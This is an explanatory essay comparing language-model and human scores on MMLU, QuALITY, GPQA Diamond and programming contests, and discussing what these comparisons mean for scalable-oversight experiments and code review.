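*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU test, and the paper's January 2021 revision reported that Mechanical Turk workers without specialist knowledge got 34.5% of the questions right. Bowman and colleagues mistakenly believed they were the first to put MMLU questions to people.

The crowd workers scored only 9.5 points better than guessing and nearly 23 points below the average of Bowman's four participants. The choice of people therefore made far more difference than the choice of prompt, which moved the model's score by 8.4 points. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from effort, since crowd workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry. The choice of people also greatly affects the date when a model first outperformed humans on MMLU. The largest version of GPT-3 scored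 43.9% with a few solved examples and 37.7% without any, so with either prompt it had outscored the crowd workers by 2020, two years before Bowman's trial.

GPT-3 therefore already met Cotra's low bar for a narrowly superhuman model on a broad exam, though its results were very uneven. It scored 69% on American foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, about what guessing would give.

The expert score on MMLU is also somewhat uncertain. The 90% in Bowman's table is an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues, who guessed part of it because they lacked results for some of the exams. The trivia enthusiast whom Bowman and colleagues excluded scored only six points lower.

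### What people gained from the model

The trial was mainly meant to test whether people who know less than a model can still get reliable answers from it, and the results were encouraging. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 points above the model's best score without them on each task. On MMLU they spent about 11 turns on each question and cleared the conversation twice, so that an earlier mistake would not affect later answers. They found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before showing the model the question, and to ask about each option separately as a true-or-false claim. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that these were real.

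Bowman and colleagues took the improvement as preliminary evidence that the model had knowledge it did not use when asked directly. If so, the model's own scores understate its capability, and its lead over the participants was larger than any of the figures above. But the people brought knowledge of their own. Suppose a participant is right 57.2% of the time, the model 65.6%, and their mistakes are independent. Then at least one of them is right on about 85% of questions:

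1 − (0.428 × 0.344) ≈ 0.85

Real mistakes overlap more than this, but a participant who was fairly good at telling when to trust the model could still reach 75.4% without drawing out any hidden knowledge.

The combined score also can't be inferred from the model's score alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) later collected 7,336 conversations in which people worked on 396 MMLU questions with one of two models. The model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

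### The limits the researchers stated

Bowman and colleagues did not claim that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable ones, partly because they had shown participants the correct answer after each question. They did this so that people could learn which strategies worked, but an overseer without an answer key has to decide alone when a method is reliable enough to use. The feedback probably had little effect on the scores. Accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, and because participants worked with the model first, anything they learned would have raised their later unaided scores and narrowed the model's lead.

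Participants were also sometimes sure of wrong answers. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the pooled vote of the people with the model reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right on only 81% of these. One question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a well-known 1939 experiment. The participant asked in two fresh conversations whether it was the laissez-faire style and whether it was the authoritarian one. The model answered false both times and praised the democratic style, which the participant chose. The correct answer in the key was authoritarian. Repeating a question in a fresh conversation can reveal that a model contradicts itself, but it doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake.

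The experiment was also limited because participants could only talk to the model, so they may have missed knowledge that further training or a look at its internals would have revealed. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had some practice at this kind of task. The researchers expect oversight to matter most when people ask a model for something quite unlike what it was trained to do, and a four-option exam provides little evidence about such cases.

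## Model and human scores on reading comprehension

In November 2022, the model in Bowman's trial scored about 27 points lower than people who had read the QuALITY stories without a time limit. Later models made up most of the difference. Any claim that one of them matched people relies on a human score of 93.5%, which Pang and colleagues measured in 2021 on a small sample of the questions.

### How careful readers scored 93.5%

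QuALITY has 6,737 questions about 381 texts. Most of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Pang and colleagues hired 22 freelance writers, half of whom had taught English or literature, to write four-option questions about the texts. They then recruited people on Mechanical Turk to check the questions. Only 45 of the 148 workers who took the entry test passed it, so the human scores on QuALITY come from people who were already good at answering such questions.

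The workers answered questions both with and without a time limit. Without the limit, a worker read the text and answered all 20 questions about it in a little under an hour, and earned up to 50 cents extra for each answer that matched the majority. These answers and the question writer's own determined the official key. Pang and colleagues dropped about 12% of the questions because the workers could not agree on an answer or thought the question was ambiguous.

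In the speed test, workers could study the question and its options for as long as they liked. When they pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to answer. A question went into the hard subset if at least three of the five workers who tried it this way got it wrong. Writers earned an extra $1.20 for each question that the speed-test workers failed but that workers without the time limit could agree on. Pang and colleagues used people to filter the questions because models did so badly on them that their mistakes would have been of little use to the writers.

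The team sampled 367 questions to measure human accuracy. The majority vote matched the answer key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones, or 93.5% overall.

A typical careful reader would score lower than the vote of three. If each reader is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the vote is right with probability

3p² − 2p³ = 0.935, which gives p ≈ 0.845

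Readers make some of the same mistakes, so a single reader probably scores between 84.5% and 93.5%. While the team was building the test, individual workers agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time. That figure is a little high because the workers' answers helped set the key.

### Model scores since 2021

Most language models in 2021 could process only a few hundred words at a time, so they could not read a whole QuALITY story. In Pang and colleagues' best baseline, software picked out about 300 words of sentences that seemed relevant to the question, and a model called DeBERTaV3-large answered from those, scoring 55.4%. The same model scored 43.3% from the question and options alone. Guessing would score 25%, so the wording of the options must contain clues to the answer.

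By 2023 some models could process a whole story at once. *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested several of them on 500 QuALITY questions without solved examples, cutting only text beyond about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The longest text in QuALITY has 7,759 tokens by Pang and colleagues' count, so the models can't have missed much. HyperAI's *Question Answering On Quality*, a table of published results, lists 83.2% for Claude 2 with five solved examples, slightly below the 84.1% for Claude 1.3. Anthropic later retested Claude 2 alongside its new models in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). The most recent score is from *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025), which gave GPT-4o the full text for all 2,086 questions in QuALITY's development set.

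The remaining rows below come from the public leaderboard that Pang and colleagues maintain. Unless noted, scores are for plain questions without solved examples. The scores come from different samples of QuALITY, so a difference of a point or two means little.

| Published | Model | What it read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large | excerpts | 55.4% |
| May 2022 | CoLISA (DeBERTaV3-large with further training) | excerpts | 62.3% |
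| November 2022 | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, best of 20 | whole story | 66.9% |
| May 2023 | Claude 1.3 | whole story | 84.8% |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | whole story | 89.2% |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 with the RAPTOR retrieval system | excerpts and summaries | 82.6% |
| January 2024 | GPT-3.5 | whole story | 74.7% |
| March 2024 | Claude 2.0 | whole story | 80.5% (84.3% with one example) |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | whole story | 89.2% (90.5% with one example) |
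| September 2024 | GPT-4o with RAPTOR | excerpts and summaries | 83.1% |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | whole story | 91.2% |
| For comparison | three careful readers, majority vote | whole story | 93.5% |

The best score rose by 22 points in the six months to May 2023 but by only two points in the next two years. Models may have been nearing the highest achievable score, since even a reader who understood every story perfectly would disagree with the answer key on a few questions. The question writer's own answer differed from the final key on about 4% of the questions, and Michael and colleagues' debaters found enough doubtful answers among the hard questions to put that maximum at about 92.5%.

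GPT-4o was 2.3 points behind the human vote, but both scores are samples. The human score has a standard error of about 1.3 points and GPT-4o's about 0.6, so the difference is

2.3 / √(1.3² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.6 standard errors

which is not enough to rule out chance. Its 91.2% is also exactly the rate at which individual workers agreed with the key. Models had therefore probably drawn level with a single careful reader by 2024, if not with GPT-4 in 2023, although nobody in these studies put the two to the same questions.

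Searches found no full-text score above 93.5% by a model from 2025 or 2026. Models released since GPT-4o are much stronger on most other tests, so one of them could probably beat the human vote if the answer key allows it, and a developer's own report may already contain such a score. Without one, there is no date to give. The closest result is on Wizwand's *ZeroSCROLLS* page, which lists a best score of 95.2% on QuALITY without naming the model. That score comes from the small ZeroSCROLLS validation set. Twenty right answers out of 21 would give 95.2%, so a single question may be worth nearly five points.

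### Why hurried readers fell first

The best baseline in the paper that introduced QuALITY already beat the workers in the speed test, who averaged 48.2%, by 7 points. But the workers improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, so a fairer date for models beating practised skimmers is spring 2022, when CoLISA passed 62%. Even the model that never saw the stories scored 43.3%, higher than the workers in their first round.

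The workers in the speed test and the untimed test came from the same pool. They answered about half of the questions correctly with 45 seconds and about nine in ten with an hour. Since the workers were equally able readers, the 43-point difference comes almost entirely from how much of the text they had time to read. Comparisons on the hard subset favour models even more, because it contains only questions that people got wrong under time pressure.

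A skimmer with a search box and a model with a retrieval system both look for a promising passage and answer from that. This isn't enough to match a careful reader, because many of the questions depend on more than one passage. Workers judged that about four in five of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, and that about one in four needed a third of the text or more. To test how well excerpts could work, Pang and colleagues searched for the relevant sentences using the correct answer, which a model wouldn't normally have. The best score with these excerpts was 78.3%, 15 points below the careful readers.

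Models therefore had to be able to take in the whole text to compete with careful readers, but that was not enough. In January 2024, GPT-3.5 was given the whole story and scored 74.7%, about 14 points below GPT-4. So GPT-4 must have understood more of what it read.

From 2021 to 2025, the best models went from scoring well below careful readers on QuALITY to roughly matching them. No documented score shows a model clearly outperforming these readers.

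### A leaderboard that stopped tracking the models

The QuALITY leaderboard, which Pang and colleagues last updated in September 2024, understates how well models do. Its top entry scores 83.1%, more than 10 points below the human score, but that entry is GPT-4o with a retrieval system called RAPTOR, and GPT-4o scores higher on QuALITY without retrieval. RAPTOR splits a text into small chunks, groups and summarises them, then summarises the summaries, and gives the model whichever pieces best fit the question. This helps when a text is too long for the model, but with texts of a few thousand words it mostly discards material the model could have used. Laitenberger and colleagues found that every retrieval method they tried on QuALITY did worse than giving the model the full text.

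The leaderboard was already out of date in 2023. QuALITY is also one of the tests in SCROLLS, a separate collection with its own rankings, where the best QuALITY score in May 2023 was 48.1%. That same month, Shaham and colleagues published their test of much stronger models.

Part of the reason is that the test set's answers are secret, so anyone who wants a score on it has to submit their model's answers. Developers found it easier to use questions whose answers they already had. Pang and colleagues list Anthropic's 66.9% from 2022 as unranked because it comes from the development set. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its models, gives ZeroSCROLLS results on the validation set because the test answers are secret.

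Later scores are more vulnerable to contamination because the development questions and answers have been free to download since the test came out, so they may be in a model's training data. The stories may be there too, but that probably helps a model much less than having seen the answers, because the test supplies the stories anyway.

Asking the questions without the story tests for either kind of contamination. Khan and colleagues' model judges did no better than chance on this test in early 2024, which is some evidence that models of that time had not memorised the answers. It is weaker evidence about models trained since, because the answers have had longer to enter their training data. A contaminated score would make models appear to match careful readers earlier than they really did.

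### Whole books

Researchers have since moved to much longer texts. In September 2025, Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* tested recent models on 100 multiple-choice questions from the ∞Bench benchmark about the plots of novels of up to about 128,000 words. GPT-4.1 got 97% right, Amazon's Nova Premier 92%, and most of the others between 80% and 90%.

∞Bench changes the names of the main characters in its novels because models might have read the originals, but the books can still be easy to recognize. In one of the sample texts that Mai and Attia print, the family in Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has become the Bronwyns, but they are still in the Hebrides, hoping for good weather for the trip to the lighthouse. In another, the dinosaurs and the company InGen are enough to identify *Jurassic Park*. A safer approach, which Mai and Attia mention but did not use, is to ask only about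 books published after the model's training data was collected. NoCha, a benchmark built in 2024, was limited to books from 2023 and 2024 for this reason.

Answering the questions may not require reading the whole book either. Laitenberger and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 30,000 tokens of relevant passages from ∞Bench novels that averaged 184,000 tokens, and it answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. This score doesn't show that the model can follow a plot from beginning to end, because it saw only about a sixth of a novel, chosen to fit the question.

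Models also did badly on a task that would be tedious but easy for a person. In another of Mai and Attia's tests, the model receives a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for, say, a riddle about cars, and has to repeat the sixth riddle. The score, out of 1, measures how closely its answer matches the original. The best model got 0.256, and GPT-4.1, which had the best score on the novels, got 0.214.

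Mai and Attia give no human scores for any of these tasks. *LongBench v2* (2025) does, for questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts, who had 15 minutes per question, got 53.7% right. The best model that answered directly scored 50.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 57.7%. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, the experts could read about 3,750 words in 15 minutes, less than half of even the shortest texts, so o1-preview's 4-point lead was again over hurried readers. The experts could search the documents, which put them in roughly the same position as the workers in Pang and colleagues' speed test, though with more time and far more to read.

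A fair comparison would need people who had finished the book. One person would take about nine hours to read an average ∞Bench novel and more than 500 to read all 58. Pang and colleagues paid their careful readers about $16 an hour. At that rate, having three people read every novel for a majority vote would cost over $25,000 for the reading alone.

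## Model and human scores on exam and science questions

The 93.5% human score on QuALITY comes from people who answered the questions. The expert score of about 90% on MMLU, which models passed in 2024, is an estimate, not a measured result. GPQA has several measured expert scores, so the date when a model first outperformed the experts depends on which one is used.

### MMLU and an estimated expert

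Only the largest version of GPT-3 outscored the crowd workers on MMLU in 2020. The three smaller versions that Hendrycks and colleagues tested all scored within a point of 25%, about what guessing gives. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other sets of questions, scored 48.9%, slightly better than the largest GPT-3.

GPT-3's lead came from recall. It could list the order of arithmetic operations, starting with parentheses, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Most crowd workers could presumably do that sum. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were mathematical or scientific subjects that need calculation, so its nine-point lead on the whole exam did not make it better than the crowd workers at everything in it.

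The table shows human and model scores on one scale. The human scores come from the crowd workers, Bowman's 2022 trial and the expert estimate.

| MMLU score | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 34.5% | crowd workers | |
| 43.9% | | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 57.2% | Bowman's four participants, average | |
| 66.0% | the same four, pooled vote | |
| 70.0% | | GPT-3.5 |
| 84% | the participant Bowman excluded | |
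| 86.4% | | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| 88.2% | | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) |
| 89.8% | experts, estimated | |
| 90.4% | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
| 90.8% | | o1 (September 2024) |
| 92.3% | | o1-preview (September 2024) |

GPT-3.5 was already four points ahead of the pooled vote, and GPT-4 beat even the trivia enthusiast Bowman and colleagues had left out. GPT-4's 20-point lead over the pooled vote could not be luck, but its 2.4-point lead over the enthusiast could be, because that person answered only 100 questions. However one counts the unaided non-experts, models had clearly outperformed them on MMLU by March 2023.

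The expert figure of 89.8% is harder to interpret. Where they could, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on the real exams the questions came from, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. The 89.8% therefore represents an imaginary person who ranks in the top 5% in 57 subjects at once. A typical doctor would score below 87% on the medical questions, and the best doctor in the country would probably do badly on the law questions. A model that scores above 89.8% has in one sense beaten a standard that no human could meet, but it has not been compared with actual specialists in any subject.

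Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the estimate in June 2024, in one of three conditions. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model scored 90.4% when the prompt included five solved examples and asked it to write out its reasoning, 88.7% with only the examples, and 88.3% with only the reasoning. Another model may have passed the estimate first. Google had earlier claimed about 90% for its Gemini Ultra model, but Anthropic lists that model at 83.7% with five solved examples, so Google's figure must depend on a different way of prompting.

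The MMLU test set has 14,079 questions, so the standard error of a 90% score is only about 0.25 points. The main uncertainty is in the human expert figure of 89.8%, and adding more questions would not reduce it.

A second doubt is that the models may have seen the questions before the exam. Students collected the MMLU questions from free websites, and anyone can download them with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) audited the test in three ways. A web search marked 13.8% of the questions as contaminated under a conservative rule, and about two-thirds in the worst subject. When the auditors changed the surface form of the questions, six models scored 7.0 points lower on average and nearly 20 points lower in law and in ethics. A test of what the models could reconstruct found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions.

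Subtracting seven points for the loss on reworded questions would lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 90.4% to about 83%, well below the expert estimate. GPT-4 would still have about 79%, above the non-experts' pooled vote of 66%. This correction is rough, because the loss differed between subjects and some rewordings may have made the questions harder for anybody. But it seems fair to treat March 2023 as a firm date for when models passed non-experts on MMLU, and 2024 as a loose one for experts.

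### Non-experts with the web

The MMLU comparison did not show whether people with a search engine would have closed the gap. David Rein, a researcher at New York University, and seven colleagues built GPQA to answer a similar question and published it in November 2023. The colleagues included Pang, Michael and Bowman, each of whom had led one of the earlier studies of reading or oversight.

After specialists wrote the 448 questions, other specialists in the same field and people trained in other fields tried to answer them. The people from other fields could use the whole internet, and Anthropic reports that they spent more than 30 minutes on each of the hardest questions. They were doctoral students and graduates, according to Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*, and they got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

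GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, as OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) recalls. This is a lead of five points, and both scores are samples. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which comes to about 2.3 points for GPT-4 and 2.2 for the outsiders if both answered all 448 questions. The standard error of the difference is then √(2.3² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.2 points, so GPT-4 was ahead by about 1.6 standard errors. That is suggestive, but a gap this size would turn up fairly often between two equally good test-takers.

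Four months later the gap was much wider. Claude 3 Opus averaged 50.4% over ten runs on the hardest part of GPQA, without web search. The outsiders scored at most a third on that part, for reasons explained below, so the lead was at least 17 points and at least four standard errors.

The outsiders had plenty of time and, unlike the model, access to the web, so this result fits the definition of a capability gap better than anything in the 2022 trial. If GPT-4's narrow lead was real, the gap may date from the model's release in March 2023, before there was a test that could reveal it. However, people and models took the same exam separately in these studies, and nobody oversaw the model.

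### Which experts?

The specialists in the original GPQA study scored 65%. Steel.dev's *GPQA Diamond*, a software vendor's page, explains that this rises to 74% after discounting mistakes the specialists recognised as slips once they had seen the answer. A box on the same page puts the human score at about 69%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of an open collection of ready-made tests hosted by the UK government, gives 65% in its introduction and 69.7% in its notes, and credits the second figure to the GPQA paper. Anthropic gave a range of 60% to 80% in March 2024.

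The figure of about 70% comes from a separate group of PhDs, whom OpenAI recruited in September 2024 to answer the questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report reprinted by Human Progress. OpenAI's 2025 article mixes the two studies by comparing GPT-4's score from November 2023 with "the expert baseline of 70%", although the specialists of 2023 had scored 65% or 74%.

The scores also belong to different sets of questions. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, while the 65% and the 34% describe the wider set. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, the team chose questions that the expert validators had answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts had. The non-experts' average on Diamond therefore cannot exceed 33.3%, and the validators' average should be close to 100%, or somewhat lower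 if the team also let in questions on which an expert had made a mistake. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page kept by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, mistakenly attributes both the 65% and the 34% to Diamond.

Neither of those scores is a fair standard for a model, because the team picked the questions by looking at who got them right. This biased the specialists' score upward and the outsiders' 33% downward. OpenAI's recruits are a useful comparison because, as far as is known, they had no part in choosing the questions, and they answered the same subset as the models. They missed about 30% of it, although earlier specialists had found those questions answerable.

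Expert accuracy on Diamond is probably somewhat higher than 65%, because the team dropped questions on which the specialists had disagreed. Comparing a model's Diamond score with the 65% therefore slightly overstates how well the model does relative to experts.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 65%

The table below shows Diamond scores, with separate columns for the model's single answers and the majority vote of many answers. The figures up to June 2024 come from Anthropic, those for o1 and o1-preview from OpenAI, GPT-5's from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the rest from the two testing companies.

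| Released | Model | Single answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 35.7% | |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | 59.5% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| September 2024 | o1 (results only) | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | 80.8% | |
| April 2025 | o3 | 84.1% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 84.5% | |
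| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 67.2% is the first score in the series above 65%. Anthropic put five solved examples in the prompt, had the model answer each question 32 times, and used the most common answer. With single answers and no examples, the model scored 59.4%. An expert answers each question once, so comparing the 67.2% with expert scores means comparing a majority vote with individual answers. Scores also vary between runs, even with voting. When Anthropic repeated the same procedure ten times with Claude 3 Opus, some scores were in the mid-50s and others in the low 60s.

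Even if one accepts the vote, the lead is only 2.2 points. The standard error is about 3.3 points for the model on 198 questions and 2.3 points for the experts on 448, so

2.2 / √(3.3² + 2.3²) ≈ 0.55 standard errors

We can conclude almost nothing from a gap that small. The model scored nearly seven points below the 74% figure, and it would have been 2.5 points behind OpenAI's recruits, who had yet to take the test. Under the most generous reading of both scores, a model first matched experts on GPQA in June 2024.

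Repeated attempts matter even more in mathematics. On the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved an average of 11.1 problems with a single attempt, which is all that students get. It solved 12.5 when OpenAI took a vote of 64 attempts, and 13.9 when a scoring program chose the best of 1,000. OpenAI's claim that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the country is based on the 13.9 score.

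### o1 against OpenAI's PhDs

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. It scored 77.3% with single answers, and taking a vote among 64 answers added less than a point. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

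This is a better comparison than the one in June. The people and the model answered the same set, nobody needed a vote, and the expert figure was new. Taking the PhDs' score as 69.7%, o1 got about 153 questions right and the PhDs about 138, a difference of 15. The standard errors are 3.0 and 3.3 points:

7.6 / √(3.0² + 3.3²) ≈ 1.7 standard errors

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when it reaches about 2 standard errors, so this one falls a little short. But the formula assumes that the model's and the PhD's mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same hard questions, the true uncertainty is smaller, and it depends on how many questions one side got right and the other got wrong. Unrelated mistakes would produce about 78 such questions, and a lead of 15 would be significant if there were 58 or fewer. OpenAI has the answers needed to check this, but its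 announcement includes only the model's totals.

The announcement also leaves out how many PhDs took part, how long they had and whether they could look things up. If OpenAI recruited only a handful in each field, the 69.7% would depend heavily on who they were, and the calculation above would understate the uncertainty. The 74% is a weak check because it covers different questions, but o1 beats it by 3.3 points, or 0.9 standard errors.

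Vals AI later ran o1 and got 73.2%, four points below OpenAI's result. OpenAI had used the maximum computing time per question, which may explain the difference. The difference is also not much more than one standard error. In the Vals AI run, o1 scored 3.5 points above the PhDs and slightly below the 74%.

The developers probably did not inflate their scores. In 2025, Epoch AI compared eight companies' reported Diamond scores with its own runs and found no difference larger than 2.8 points. Its runs had standard errors of two to three points, so it could only have detected exaggeration of about four to six points or more, but that is enough to rule out a habit of reporting scores from voting over several answers as single-answer scores.

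### Physics and chemistry

o1's average hides large differences between subjects. It scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI's figures for o1 and GPT-4o, by field and overall, fit together only if Diamond has roughly 86 physics questions, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology:

(86 × 92.8 + 93 × 64.7 + 19 × 69.2) / 198 ≈ 77.3

Outside physics, o1 got about 65% of 112 questions right, four points below the PhDs' overall average. Its overall lead over them came entirely from physics. The biology score is very weak evidence by itself, because it covers only 19 questions and has a standard error of about 11 points.

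OpenAI did not report the PhDs' scores by field, so it is unclear whether o1 beat the chemists. If the chemists did as well as the PhDs overall, o1 trailed them by about five points, which is one standard error. But chemistry may be the hardest part of the test, and the chemists may have scored 60%.

The pattern fits what OpenAI had changed, which was to have o1 reason at length before answering. GPT-4o, which doesn't do this, scored 59.5% in physics and 40.2% in chemistry. o1 scored 33 points higher in physics, 25 higher in chemistry and 8 higher in biology. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. Someone who remembers the uncertainty relation can work this out in a few lines. Many chemistry questions also take several steps, but each step may depend on knowing how a particular compound behaves,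 and longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

For a sandwiching experiment, a model's score in the relevant field matters more than its average across fields. In September 2024, a researcher could probably have found a model that clearly outperformed specialist judges in physics, but would have had trouble finding one in chemistry. Models closed the gap in chemistry no later than 2025. Grok 4, released in July of that year, missed an average of about 23.5 of the 198 questions in Vals AI's runs, so it would have scored about 75% in chemistry even if all its mistakes had been there.

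### From a lead to a ceiling

On 198 questions, a model must score about 78% to beat the PhDs' 69.7% by two standard errors. The experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in March 2025 and o3 did in April. By August, GPT-5's 84.5% was 3.7 standard errors above the PhDs' score, and it also exceeded the 74% expert estimate and the top of Anthropic's 60% to 80% range. The date when models passed experts on GPQA could therefore be placed anywhere from September 2024, when a model first beat experts on the same questions, to spring 2025, when the lead became too large to attribute to chance.

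These dates assume that the model was run with suitable settings. In December 2025, Inspect Evals ran GPT-5.1 on Diamond and got 65.2%, below the PhDs, while Vals AI measured 86.6% for the same model. The Inspect run took about two minutes, against 70 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 92.9%, so GPT-5.1 probably did little or no reasoning before answering. A study that ran it this way would have found that PhDs still outperformed one of the strongest models of the day.

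Contamination is also a concern for GPQA, as it is for MMLU, because the questions have been public since November 2023. It is less of a concern for o1's score, which came only ten months later, than for scores from 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced FrontierScience, a harder test with more than 700 questions and tasks, and held most of them back to detect contamination. GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, solved 77% of the short olympiad-style science questions and 25% of the research tasks. A low score on FrontierScience does not mean that PhDs would do better, because OpenAI's announcement compares models only with one another and reports that the question writers discarded some tasks that OpenAI's models had solved.

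By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 95.5% on GPQA Diamond, or about nine wrong answers out of 198, and some of those may be due to errors in the answer key. On Vals AI's final list, 96 of 138 entries score above the PhDs OpenAI tested, and only four fall below the 34% that non-experts with web access scored. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, scores 88.9%.

Vals AI has archived GPQA and no longer runs it on new models because scores are saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index on 4 September for the same reason, and added tests with more private questions that developers cannot train on. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis had dropped MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, in an earlier overhaul.

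## Programming contests, bug finding and code review

On QuALITY, MMLU and GPQA, models and people both answered the questions. An overseer only has to judge, and judging code can be easier than writing it, since the judge can run a program and check the output. A judge who finds one input on which the program fails can reject it, but can't accept it with confidence without ruling out failures on the inputs they didn't try. The date when models overtook people at writing code may therefore be quite different from the date when people could no longer judge what the models wrote.

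### Contest results from GPT-4o to GPT-5

Programming contests give the clearest record of how well models write code compared with people. On the website Codeforces, contestants write a program to solve a given problem, and it must produce the right output on a set of tests within limits on running time and memory. The site rates contestants much as chess players are rated, so someone rated 400 points higher than another contestant should finish ahead of them about ten times in eleven.

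OpenAI published programming contest ratings for its models in September 2024, in the same announcement where it reported that o1 had beaten PhDs on GPQA. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added more ratings five months later.

| Reported | System | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
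| September 2024 | o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| September 2024 | o1-ioi (o1 with further training on contest problems) | 1807 | 93rd |
| February 2025 | o1-ioi with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| February 2025 | o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI simulated these contests instead of entering them. It used problems from the site's top division, all newer than the models' training data, and allowed ten submissions per problem.

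In this series, o1-preview was the first model to outperform the typical contestant. AlphaCode 2, an earlier Google system, had already reached the 85th percentile, but it generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and used a hand-built procedure to pick ten. Elicitation also made a large difference to OpenAI's results. Without retraining o1-ioi, the researchers raised its rating from 1807 to 2092 by discarding programs that failed each problem's example tests, and to 2214 by also grouping and ranking the remaining programs.

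It also entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as the human contestants: ten hours, six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. OpenAI estimated that 50 submissions picked at random would have scored 156. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score was 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. They later gave the same problems to o3, which scored 396 with the normal limit of 50.

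The next milestone came at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, where OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that, according to OpenAI, the system had the same five hours as the students and an official ICPC judge marked its submissions. OpenAI's statement, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced on 17 September (Willison, 2025), says that GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, as many as the best human team, and that an unreleased experimental model solved the hardest one on the ninth submission. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, which would have placed it second among the teams.

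The humans in these comparisons are much stronger than those in most of the earlier studies. Bowman's participants were a handful of recruits, while the ICPC figure is for the best team in a world final. Even a contestant at the 11th percentile on Codeforces can program, so models had presumably outperformed non-programmers well before 2024. A one-problem lead in a single contest is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with o3's rating from seven months earlier.

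Contestants and models also see the same problem statement, so no information is withheld from the contestants. The time limit is harder to interpret. Both get five hours, but a model can write thousands of programs in parallel, and some of the students would probably have solved more problems with another day.

The main limitation of programming contests for studying oversight is that nobody has to read the winning program, because organisers score entries with tests prepared in advance. A judge with good tests could have supervised every model in the table without being able to solve any of the problems.

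### Paid reviewers and CriticGPT

An overseer usually has no such tests. In June 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which directly compared how well models and paid programmers find mistakes in code. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which they called CriticGPT, to comment on faults in a given piece of code.

To get programs with known bugs, the researchers had contractors take code that ChatGPT had written, insert a subtle bug, and describe it as if they had just caught it in review. They also asked the contractors to run a critic model on the altered code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for them and for the models. A separate test set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself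 and a contractor had already pointed out.

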